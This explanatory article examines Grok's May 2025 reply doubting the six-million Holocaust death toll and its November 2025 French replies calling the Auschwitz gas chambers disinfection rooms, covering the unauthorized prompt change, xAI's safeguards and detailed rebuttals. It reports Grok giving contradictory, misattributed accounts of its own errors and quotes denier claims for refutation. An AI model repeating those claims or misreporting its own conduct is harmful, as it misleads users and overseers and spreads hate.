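# Grok and Holocaust denial: the May 2025 and November 2025 incidents

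## Grok on X and what counts as Holocaust denial

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network X, formerly Twitter. In May 2025 it posted a reply expressing skepticism about the established finding that Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. In November 2025 it falsely told French-speaking users that the gas chambers at Auschwitz, where the SS murdered people, were for disinfection. Paris prosecutors added the French replies to an existing criminal investigation of X.

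### How the reply bot works

The Grok reply bot, the @grok account on X, answers questions in public, whereas most people use chatbots in a private window. A user writes a post containing "@grok", usually underneath someone else's post, and asks something like "is this real?". xAI's software then assembles a text for the language model to continue. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every user's message to steer the answers, followed by the thread and the user's question. The model may also search public X posts and the web, and according to X's help page, Grok itself determines whether to do so. The model generates a reply piece by piece, picking likely continuations, and the account posts it under the question. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact,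 that the replies are usually under 450 characters.

No person reads Grok's replies before they appear, and the volume alone would make that impossible. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of requests over three months. At that rate, it posted more than four million replies that week. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the first Holocaust incident, and measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes for a reply. X warns on its help page that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". Bobek and colleagues cite a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Grok's answers agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time.

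Few people see a typical Grok reply. The median reply in the spring 2025 sample got 44 views and no likes, and Mei and colleagues found that half of the replies they followed had 20 views or fewer after two days. The Holocaust replies were unusual in attracting attention. A false answer that one person reads and ignores doesn't make the news, so the two publicised cases are a poor guide to how many such answers there have been.

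Grok can give different answers to the same question, partly because of its system prompt. xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025. The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quoted one of the reply bot's instructions: "You are extremely skeptical." Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

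Earlier posts in a thread can also influence Grok's answer, at least when the prompt encourages it. The best demonstration came in July 2025, between the two Holocaust incidents, when the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A statement on the @grok account, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, reported "multiple ablations", or tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. The tests pointed to three lines in the prompt. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to the statement, these lines led the bot to give more weight to matching earlier posts in the thread, including hate speech, than to answering responsibly. CBS News quoted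 Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

That explanation covers only July. Outsiders also had trouble checking it because, as Willison pointed out, the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published by then. A published prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the bot was running on any particular day.

The @grok account also causes confusion because it carries both the model's automatic replies and occasional posts by xAI's staff. CBS News attributed a July notice about removing the offensive posts to xAI, while Czopek attributed it to Grok. The difference matters because a company statement about a malfunction may rest on logs and tests, whereas a chatbot generates its explanation through the same process that produced the error.

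The wording of a question also affects Grok's answer, sometimes strangely. xAI described two cases involving Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Willison recorded. When a user asked for its surname, the model, having none, searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When a user asked "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI adjusted the prompts in response. *Don't Change My View* (2025) prints the Grok 4 prompt as the baseline for an experiment on bias. That prompt includes an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier output of Grok's that turns up in a search.

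Leading questions do not reliably get slanted answers from chatbots. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots with neutral and leading questions about conspiracy theories. The chatbots gave a factual rebuttal to 78% of the leading questions and 73% of the neutral ones. But those were single questions in new chats, and users on X often write almost nothing themselves. The coding instructions in *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of verification requests on X, treat the wording of the query as uninformative because it is almost always just "is this true?". If someone tags @grok under a post that denies the gas chambers, the post in effect serves as the question.

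### Denial and distortion

The usual reference text is the *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. IHRA's member countries adopted it by consensus in Toronto on 10 October 2013. It has no legal force. It describes denial as "any attempt to claim that the Holocaust/Shoah did not take place". Denial may also include publicly "calling into doubt the use of principal mechanisms of destruction", and gas chambers are the first example listed.

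Distortion means accepting that the Holocaust happened but misrepresenting it. IHRA lists several forms, such as blaming Jews for their own genocide or shifting responsibility for the death camps from Nazi Germany to other nations. The relevant form here is "gross minimization of the number of the victims", contrary to reliable sources. The US State Department uses IHRA's wording, including this phrase, on its page *Defining Holocaust Distortion and Denial*, which carries the date of the Toronto meeting. Czopek lists the page as a source for the May incident.

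The November replies are clearly Holocaust denial, because they called the Auschwitz gas chambers disinfection rooms and so denied a principal mechanism of the killing. IHRA's *Understanding Holocaust Distortion* (2021) traces the history of this argument. Paul Rassinier and Robert Faurisson wrote some of the earliest denial literature in France. Later the German-Canadian denier Ernst Zündel commissioned Fred Leuchter, an American who called himself an engineer but had no technical training, to argue that killing people with poison gas at Auschwitz and Majdanek had been impossible. The German chemist Germar Rudolf followed with "investigations" of Zyklon B, the cyanide-based pesticide that the SS used both to kill lice and to murder people. Historians and scientists have refuted these claims at length, but the texts are still online, where a chatbot's web search can find them, and they are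 presumably in its training data.

The May incident is harder to classify. IHRA's guide gives as an example of distortion any claim that the true death toll is several million below six million. It adds that scholarly estimates run from 5.3 to 6.2 million and that most experts accept 5.7 million. Grok gave no lower number. It professed skepticism about the accepted figure "without primary evidence", then called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". Read strictly, the reply doesn't reduce the death toll by any specific amount, though it invites readers to do so. Distortion still seems a better label than denial, since Grok affirmed the genocide but cast unfounded doubt on its size.

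Others count disputing the death toll as denial. The American Jewish Committee's *Everything You Need to Know About Holocaust Denial, Distortion, and Trivialization* puts denying the six million on a par with denying the gas chambers. In The Jerusalem Post's *IHRA agrees on new definition of Holocaust denial*, a supporter of the IHRA definition said that under it, anyone who claims only two million Jews died is a denier. Czopek called the May reply "unfounded Holocaust denialism". The definition gives this view some support, because its opening sentence on denial includes denying "the extent of the extermination". The label matters mainly in court. Denial is a crime in France, while distortion, according to IHRA's guide, often takes forms that the law does not punish.

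Applying IHRA's definition to software is also odd, because IHRA wrote it with people in mind. It refers to an "attempt" and to an "effort to exonerate" National Socialism. But IHRA acknowledges in its guide that some distortion comes from ignorance, and holds that distortion lends legitimacy to more dangerous forms of hatred whatever the motive. One can therefore classify what Grok posted without deciding whether a chatbot can attempt anything or has a state of mind.

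### What tests of chatbots have found

The largest recent comparison comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Between the two incidents, from August to October 2025, its researchers ran more than 25,000 chats with six models. The chats covered 37 topics across anti-Jewish bias (which includes Holocaust denial), anti-Zionist bias and extremism. They included survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. Human and AI evaluators scored whether the model had recognised the harmful idea and countered it.

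Grok had the lowest overall score of the six models, 21 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80, GPT-5 57, DeepSeek R1 50, Gemini 2.5 49 and Llama 4 31. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* gives the scores, and Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* gives most of the model versions. Grok scored zero on five of the fifteen tests.

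Grok's results on each type of test are more informative than its total score. It did well on survey questions, with top marks on anti-Jewish bias, but Gizmodo reports that its problems began when the tests became more open-ended. Other models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) found that the models on average did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, where some wrote arguments supporting a hateful text without a warning or counterargument. An ADL researcher told JNS that one of the documents was an article denying the Holocaust, which the model had to summarise and support. A chatbot can evidently answer a direct question about antisemitism correctly and still argue for an antisemitic text when a user supplies one. Tagging Grok under a denier's post seems closer to supplying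 such a text than to asking a direct question.

The score of 21 does not measure how often Grok denies the Holocaust. It combines results for antisemitic tropes with those for anti-Zionist and extremist material, and ADL found that the models generally handled traditional anti-Jewish tropes and Holocaust denial better than the rest. The announcement gives no separate score for denial or for individual languages, though a French score would have been useful given the French-language incident. None of the five test formats reproduces a public thread on X. ADL also says the results reflect a moment in time, and as of December 2026 the testing is more than a year old.

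Models can go wrong by relying on poor search results, and better training may not fix this. Jewish Louisville's *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* cites an ADL researcher's example of an unnamed model that answered a prompt on the Holocaust by citing a piece in The Unz Review with references to "Jewish financiers". The researcher called it "very low-hanging fruit" that the model should have avoided.

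Whether a reply counts as denial depends a good deal on how strictly testers grade it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tests models for historical revisionism, is strict. An answer fails if it describes a revisionist claim approvingly without making clear that the claim is false, and it also fails if it corrects a few terms but keeps the revisionist tone. The May reply, which cast doubt on the figure but called the tragedy "undeniable", would probably fail under rules like these, though a more lenient grader might give it credit for the second half.

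The audit by FitzGerald and colleagues is of limited use here because it dates from late 2024, tested the older Grok-2 Mini, and did not cover Holocaust denial. It tested an ordinary and a "Fun Mode" version of Grok on nine conspiracy theories, from the Kennedy assassination to Hurricane Milton. Both versions tended to present conspiracy claims and the official account as though they deserved equal weight, especially Fun Mode. The chatbots in the audit handled the few antisemitic questions better. As a group, they responded with particularly strong disapproval when the researchers suggested that Jewish elites want white people to die out, and even Fun Mode declined to give two sides on supposed Israeli involvement in the September 11 attacks. The researchers suspected that companies build safeguards topic by topic, with special care for anything that might look racist, which would leave a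 topic unprotected if nobody had thought of it.

Chatbots' answers can also vary by language. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kuznetsova and colleagues that did include the Holocaust and found that ChatGPT dealt with false narratives better in English than in Ukrainian. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat (the last two since renamed) on Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, and tracks whether their answers include a moral judgement. Over 80% of Bard's answers to English questions about specific atrocities against Poles included one; for the same questions in Russian, the share was a quarter of that. Neither study tested Grok, and a missing moral judgement is a much smaller failing than a false statement about a gas chamber, but both studies give reason to doubt that a chatbot that answers correctly in English will also do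 so in French.

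## May 2025: Grok doubts the figure of six million

The May incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone altered the Grok reply bot's system prompt. For several hours the bot answered unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans, particularly farmers, face an organised campaign of killing. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives as examples questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on farmers. She told the Associated Press that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the answer (Newsday, 2025). Chatbot replies usually vary, but these kept making nearly the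 same points.

The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The AP story also dates the fixes to Wednesday.

On Thursday 15 May a user asked Grok, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" The question contained no denial that Grok could have echoed. CTech's *Musk's Grok AI doubts Holocaust death toll* gives the whole reply. Grok began with the accepted figure, around six million between 1941 and 1945, but presented it as a claim in records "often cited by mainstream sources". It then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It ended by calling the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and condemning the genocide. Grok falsely claimed that primary evidence was missing, and it hinted without any support that someone might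 have falsified the count.

Press reports disagree about the dates, but X encodes the time of posting in each post's number. In July, sixteen members of Congress linked to both the Holocaust reply and xAI's statement in a letter to Musk, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator John Hickenlooper's office published. The numbers in those links show that Grok posted the reply at 7:01 a.m. Pacific daylight time (14:01 UTC) on 15 May. xAI posted its statement at 6:08 p.m., when it was already 16 May in Europe. xAI gave the time of the prompt change in "PST", but California was on daylight time, so the change probably happened at 10:15 UTC on 14 May, almost 28 hours before the Holocaust reply.

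### What xAI explained and what Grok added

xAI wrote in its statement that an unauthorized change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. VentureBeat printed the full text, which does not mention the Holocaust. It doesn't mention South Africa either, though the date and time leave little doubt about which replies xAI meant. xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the altered prompt.

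Grok itself linked the Holocaust reply to the unauthorized change. When a user asked on Friday 16 May why it had doubted the death toll, it answered that its skepticism "was due to an unauthorized change to my programming", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). In another follow-up, which Futurism (2025) quoted, Grok called the reply the result of a "programming error, not intentional denial" and added that xAI had blamed "a rogue employee's action". xAI's statement implies that an employee made the change, since xAI promises in it to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but it doesn't contain that phrase. "Rogue employee" was Grok's own expression, which it also used in a joking post about the South Africa replies that VentureBeat quoted.

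Several accounts treat the two explanations as one. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the company attributed the Holocaust reply to the unauthorized change, but it quotes no company statement saying so. The members of Congress wrote that xAI had issued a statement blaming the Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification", but the post of 15 May that their letter cites contains no such statement. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust reply and the unauthorized change were connected. The Decoder's version looks right, because none of these reports quotes xAI on the Holocaust reply. The other accounts probably misattribute Grok's posts to the company.

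xAI had blamed an employee before. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the response of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to Babuschkin, Musk had no part in it and xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he added. Less than three months later, another change got past xAI's review.

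In May xAI promised three safeguards:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

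None of these measures deals directly with Holocaust denial. Publishing the prompts helps only if xAI keeps the public copy up to date, which it had failed to do by July. Willison blamed manual updating and urged the company to automate it. The review requirement protects against unauthorized edits but not against bad instructions that xAI approves. Czopek recounts that xAI itself updated the public instructions before the "MechaHitler" posts of July, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The monitoring team can respond only once a reply is public. The members of Congress asked in their letter of 21 July what checks xAI had actually introduced, and gave it until 11 August to answer.

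### Whether the ordinary prompt could have been enough

The prompt that xAI published after the incident suggests a different explanation. It told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Grok might well have applied those instructions to a death toll that nearly every mainstream source accepts. If so, it was following its normal instructions, and the Holocaust reply can be explained without a rogue employee.

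The timing favours this explanation. If xAI removed the altered prompt on Wednesday, when the South Africa replies stopped, it was no longer in place at 7:01 on Thursday morning. But xAI never said when it reversed the change, and Grok's phrase "corrected by May 15" is too vague to establish the time.

The wording of the reply points more towards the altered prompt. Zeynep Tufekci, a researcher who studies AI, got Grok to produce what it called its verbatim instructions. The instructions were to accept "white genocide" as real "even if the query is unrelated", to "highlight the need for more primary data" and to remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives" that dismissed the claim. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025) printed the passage. Tufekci thought that someone had meant to write a narrow instruction for questions about racial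 violence, but had worded the opening so badly that it applied to everything. The Holocaust reply also combines skepticism, a reference to mainstream sources and a demand for primary evidence. The quoted lines of the ordinary prompt account for the first two but not the third. The Decoder suggested that the reply might have been an unintended side effect of the South Africa instruction.

Grok's later answers are also some evidence that the ordinary prompt wasn't the only cause. Grok gave the accepted figure when The Independent checked on 18 May, and The Decoder found it using mainstream academic sources on 21 May. If the "extremely skeptical" line was still in the prompt, it didn't reliably produce doubt about the Holocaust. But if Grok's answers vary, the line could still have produced such doubt occasionally, and a few checks could easily have missed it.

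The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa would have been added to a general instruction to be skeptical. There may also be other causes. The Decoder noted that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation by April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control. One direct test would be to ask the model the same question a few hundred times with each version of the prompt. xAI reported similar tests in July, but mentioned none in its May statement.

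### Why Grok's explanation is weak evidence

Grok's accounts of what had happened contradicted each other. One follow-up attributed "my skepticism about Holocaust figures" to the prompt change. Another, which Futurism also quoted, described the original reply as "nuanced, not skeptical", although that reply contains the words "I'm skeptical". Grok's answers about South Africa were also inconsistent. It told one user that it had instructions to accept white genocide as real, but when the broadcaster CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, it answered no, according to Engadget.

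These contradictions are unsurprising given how language models work. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. The models may also invent reasons or tell users what those users seem to want to hear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that developers train models to write fluent and knowledgeable text rather than faithful reports about themselves. A coherent explanation can therefore have little to do with the actual cause.

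Experiments on self-explanation have produced mixed results. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases. Grok's situation is fairly similar, since the question is whether a line in the prompt shaped an answer. Binder and colleagues, however, trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and their results suggested that it had some information that an outside observer lacked. The overview concludes that any such ability is narrow and unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more hopeful that training can improve self-reports, but nothing suggests that xAI had trained Grok for this.

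Even a model with good introspection would have struggled to explain Thursday's reply. When Grok answered on Friday, it was generating a new reply without a record of the computation behind the earlier one, and it had no evident access to xAI's deployment logs. But xAI's statement about an "unauthorized modification" was by then public on X, which Grok could search. Grok may have applied the company's explanation for a different incident to this one.

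The prompt that Grok recited to Tufekci deserves a little more weight, because a model can copy text from its context. In February, the instruction that users found turned out to be real. Platformer still cautioned against trusting the recited prompt, since chatbots also make up text. xAI has not confirmed the wording.

### How historians reach six million

Grok's doubt rested on a supposed lack of primary evidence. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, hundreds of thousands of pages of German documents record the killing, though no single Nazi document accounts for every death. The documents include statistical reports that the SS statistician Richard Korherr compiled for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The Jewish Virtual Library cites an April 1943 letter in which Himmler's office corrected Korherr's wording to disguise what the figures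 meant.

The German records have gaps. Futurism's rebuttal of Grok wrongly claimed that Germany had retained the Nazi archives "in their totality". About Holocaust's *How do we know how many Jews died in the Holocaust?* explains that the Germans stopped compiling statistics of murdered Jews for the last year and a half of the war and destroyed many camp records. But they habitually made several copies of documents, and enough survived for researchers to estimate deportations to some of the camps.

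Historians estimate the death toll in two main ways. One is to add up the deaths by place and method of killing. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum counts about 2.7 million Jews murdered at five killing centres, including roughly a million at Auschwitz and 925,000 at Treblinka. It also counts about 2 million killed in mass shootings, 800,000 to a million who died in ghettos and other camps, and at least 250,000 killed elsewhere. These figures total between 5.75 and 5.95 million.

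The other method compares the Jewish population before the war with the number of survivors, allowing for people who fled. *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust*, published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, applies it to Greece, for example, where 77,380 Jews lived in 1940. The Germans and their allies deported more than 62,000 of them, and about 2,000 returned, which leaves some 60,000 dead. In 1947 there were 10,230 Jews in Greece, including those who had returned. About 7,000 more people are unaccounted for. They may have died as forced labourers or partisans, or may have emigrated, so the estimate for Greece is 60,000 to 67,000. Similar calculations for 22 countries and territories give a total between 5,596,029 and 5,860,129.

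Different researchers have reached different totals:

| Researcher | Jewish victims | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald Reitlinger | 4.58 million | Prewar populations, deportations, shootings and survivors |
| Raul Hilberg | 5.1 million | 1937 populations, with a separate count by place of death |
| Yisrael Gutman and Robert Rozett | 5.60–5.86 million | Country studies by several specialists |
| Jacob Robinson | 5.82 million | Wartime reports on camps, ghettos and killing operations |
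| Jacob Lestchinsky | 5.96 million | 1939 populations |

Grobman, who gives Reitlinger's total, puts the margin of error at about half a million. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Who came up with the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust?*, the German historian Wolfgang Benz arrived at 5.29 to 6 million, though Grobman gives his figure as 6.27 million. The Jerusalem Post also quotes Yad Vashem's researchers as saying that every serious academic study gives between five and six million. Even by Reitlinger's early count, which falls below that range, the Nazis murdered more than four and a half million Jews.

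Victims' names provide a further check on the figure. Bloomberg (2025) reported that by November 2025 Yad Vashem had documented the names of more than 80% of the victims. Many of those not yet named came from the former Soviet Union, where the Nazis destroyed records.

Grok defended itself by citing "academic debate on exact figures". Historians do disagree about the total, over such things as wartime border changes, refugees who appear in two countries' statistics and incomplete Soviet data. Yad Vashem thinks the number of survivors recorded in Poland may be too high, which would make the true losses greater. Historians have a range because they have worked through the primary evidence that Grok said was missing. Their disagreement does not support the suggestion that someone inflated the figure for political reasons.

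Yad Vashem and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum appear not to have commented on the May controversy. The press reports quote no statement about Grok's reply from them or any similar body. CTech mentioned sharp criticism from Holocaust scholars but did not name them. Czopek's sources include the museum's page on the number of victims, but this is a general reference page, not a response to Grok.

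## November 2025: Grok's French replies about the Auschwitz gas chambers

Six months after casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll, Grok denied that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for killing people. On Monday 17 November 2025, users were asking it questions in French under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant. One asked whether the gas chambers were originally disinfection rooms for preventing infectious diseases. A Euronews video report described that user's account as spreading antisemitic claims and praising Hitler.

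Grok agreed. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) printed the fullest English version of the reply, in which Grok wrote that the plans of the crematoria "do indeed show" facilities for disinfecting against typhus with Zyklon B. It added that the cyanide residues in the buildings were too small for repeated killings, and that the accepted "narrative" survived because of laws, one-sided education and a cultural taboo. All three claims are false, and deniers have made them for decades.

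The reply had a million views by 18:00 GMT on Wednesday 19 November and was still visible then, according to the AFP report in The Times of Israel, *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. The Guardian's *French Authorities Investigate Alleged Holocaust Denial Posts on Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025) reports that it stayed up for three days in total.

### The building plans

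The SS did use Zyklon B for disinfection at Auschwitz, which makes the claim about the plans sound more reasonable than it is. The camp had delousing rooms in its laundry, stores and hospital, and in "Kanada", the section where the SS kept the belongings of deported Jews. The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, that these were simple structures suited only to treating clothes. Plans of some of the crematoria, by contrast, include undressing rooms, gas chambers with openings for Zyklon B, large cremation ovens, and lifts for moving corpses, which delousing clothes would not require.

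The SS also kept a complete inventory of the disinfection rooms in the camp complex, dated 30 July 1943. Paweł Sawicki, a spokesperson for the Memorial, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the gas chambers are not on it. The SS had finished all four crematoria at Birkenau, the largest part of the complex, by that date, so the gas chambers there already existed when the list was made.

Documents on Zyklon B shipments use euphemisms such as "material for the resettlement of Jews" and "for special treatment". These would be strange terms for a pesticide used only to kill lice. The Auschwitz Memorial's *Stop denial* page, which briefly answers common false claims, notes that deniers have no explanation for the euphemisms.

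Anyone using cyanide gas in a closed room has to clear it afterwards, whatever the purpose, so the ventilation that Grok cited as a further sign of disinfection does not show that the gas was used for disinfection. Green's *The Chemistry of Auschwitz* quotes the historian Jean-Claude Pressac's reconstruction of a gassing in Crematorium II on 13 March 1943. The SS murdered 1,492 women, children and old people from the Kraków ghetto with six kilograms of Zyklon B, and all of them died within five minutes. The fans then ran for 15 to 20 minutes before the Sonderkommando, prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria, went in to remove the bodies.

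Fred Leuchter, whose report is a main source of the disinfection myth, took a supposed lack of ventilation as proof that there had been no gassings, the same conclusion Grok's replies drew from the presence of ventilation. He wrote that the buildings had no exhaust systems and no provision for sealed doors. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Auschwitz-Birkenau Gas Chambers* rebuts both claims by citing the SS's own blueprints, which mark extraction ducts in the walls of Crematoria II and III, and a March 1943 letter in which Karl Bischoff, the head architect, ordered gas-tight doors with a rubber-sealed spy-hole.

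### The cyanide residues

Grok attributed its claim about residues to "controversial independent analyses", according to Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok*. Grok did not name the analyses, but the argument is Leuchter's. His work was not independent, since Ernst Zündel commissioned it for his own trial in 1988 and, according to Green, paid $35,000 for it.

Leuchter went to Auschwitz without official permission and chipped fist-sized lumps of brick and mortar out of the ruins. He took about 30 from the gas chambers and crematoria, and one from a delousing building for comparison. An American laboratory found 1.1 to 7.9 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in 14 of the gas chamber samples and none in the rest. The delousing sample contained more than 1,000 milligrams per kilogram. Leuchter wrongly concluded that nobody had used the buildings to kill people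 with gas.

The sampling method made low readings almost inevitable. Cyanide gas reacts with the surface of a wall and barely penetrates it. James Roth, who managed the laboratory, later put the depth at about ten micrometres, a tenth of the width of a hair. But Leuchter had told the laboratory that the samples concerned a worker's compensation case, so it ground up each sample whole. If a sample was three centimetres thick, the layer that might contain cyanide made up about one part in 3,000 of the powder. Most of the plaster on the gas chamber walls had also disappeared by 1988, along with any residue on it.

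Dilution can't explain the whole difference, because the laboratory ground up the delousing sample too. Much of the rest comes from how the SS used the gas. Insects are much harder to kill with cyanide than people are. A concentration of 300 parts per million can kill a person within minutes, whereas delousing could take up to 16,000 parts per million for more than 20 hours, according to Green. Leuchter wrongly assumed that the gas chambers would have needed more gas than the delousing rooms.

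The length of exposure also differed. The Auschwitz Memorial's *Leuchter Report* page compares half an hour of gas a day in the gas chambers with 24 hours in the delousing rooms. The Kraków scientists whose study is described below thought the concentration in the gas chambers hardly ever exceeded 1,000 parts per million. If exposure is measured as concentration multiplied by time, a delousing room at full strength would have received nearly 800 times as much in a day as a gas chamber at 1,000 parts per million.

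Weather further widened the gap in cyanide residue, because the delousing buildings are still standing while the Birkenau gas chambers have been in ruins since the end of the war. Markiewicz, Gubala and Labedz (1994), in *A Study of the Cyanide Compounds Content In The Walls*, estimated that about 45 years of rain had rinsed the ruins with a column of water at least 35 metres high. To test the effect of rinsing, they exposed two pieces of plaster to cyanide and poured a litre of water over each. The water removed 82.5% of the cyanide from one and 90.7% from the other.

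Deniers also point to Prussian blue, a very durable compound of iron and cyanide that visibly stains the walls of some delousing rooms but not those of the Birkenau gas chambers. Leuchter assumed that cyanide gas must produce it, which Green calls his primary mistake. Whether it forms depends on concentration, moisture, acidity and the materials in the wall. Germar Rudolf, a denier trained in chemistry, tried to make some and failed. Conditions in the delousing rooms and the gas chambers were so different that the lack of visible blue stains in the gas chambers is very weak evidence that cyanide wasn't used there.

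Markiewicz and colleagues, of the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków, took samples of one or two grams with the museum's help, choosing the places best sheltered from rain, and photographed the work. A separate group at the institute analysed each sample three times, using a method that could detect 3 to 4 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram. By design, the method did not measure Prussian blue, so the readings aren't directly comparable with Leuchter's.

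| Place | Samples containing cyanide | Highest reading (micrograms per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Living quarters | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Cellars of Block 11, site of an early gassing | 2 of 3 | 28 |
| Crematorium I | 4 of 7 | 292 |
| Crematorium II | 6 of 7 | 640 |
| Crematorium III | 7 of 7 | 68 |
| Crematorium IV | 4 of 5, plus a trace in the fifth | 500 |
| Crematorium V | 6 of 7 | 248 |
| Clothes fumigation facilities | 11 of 16 | 900 |

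Leuchter's explanation for the cyanide traces in the gas chambers, a fumigation "once, long ago", fits the evidence poorly. The SS probably fumigated the living quarters during the typhus epidemic of 1942, but these contained no detectable cyanide. The Birkenau crematoria could not have been fumigated during that epidemic, because the first of them did not open until March 1943.

Leaving out Prussian blue excludes much of the cyanide in the delousing rooms, which would matter if the aim were to compare total cyanide there with total cyanide in the gas chambers. To find out whether the gas chambers were exposed to cyanide at all, the right comparison is with ordinary living quarters. Chemistry alone can't show who was in the room when the gas was released, but documents and witness testimony do.

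In 1945, the Kraków institute had also found cyanide on ventilation covers from Crematorium II and in hair left at the camp. Grok's reply was correct that the residues in the ruins are small, but small residues are expected after brief gassings and decades of rain.

### Laws, taboo and "lobbies"

Grok's third claim was that people believe in the gas chambers because of "laws suppressing questioning" and a taboo on examining the evidence. But much of the evidence dates from the war. In *Holocaust denial*, a podcast transcript from the Auschwitz Memorial, two of the museum's historians describe accounts that Sonderkommando prisoners wrote and buried near the crematoria. The Polish underground also collected testimony from people who had escaped or left the camp, and sent reports to London. The museum holds more than 400 volumes of witness accounts.

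Deniers have also been able to argue their case in court in England, which has no law against Holocaust denial. The British writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher there for calling him a denier, and lost in 2000. Faced with evidence of cyanide on the ventilation covers, he argued that the room was used for "fumigating objects or cadavers". History News Network's *David Irving* records the judge's reply: "what is the point of gassing a corpse?" The judge found that "no objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" the gas chambers, according to the judgment quoted in the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*. The Jewish Chronicle reported that Grok had also claimed the chambers were for disinfecting dead bodies, but the Grok text it printed doesn't mention bodies.

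A person can oppose the French law against Holocaust denial without doubting the facts about Auschwitz. Green, for example, rejects such laws and thinks prosecutions help deniers pose as victims, but he still finds the deniers' chemical arguments worthless.

In further comments, Grok turned to conspiracy theory, writing of "lobbies" with "disproportionate influence through control of the media", political funding and cultural narratives, The Guardian reported. The Associated Press story *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that the posts also listed Jewish public figures. The idea that Jews secretly control the media and politics is a standard part of denial literature, as the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Holocaust Denial* describes. Deniers need such a story to explain why thousands of witnesses and historians agree that the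 Holocaust happened.

### The Auschwitz Memorial's answer and Grok's retractions

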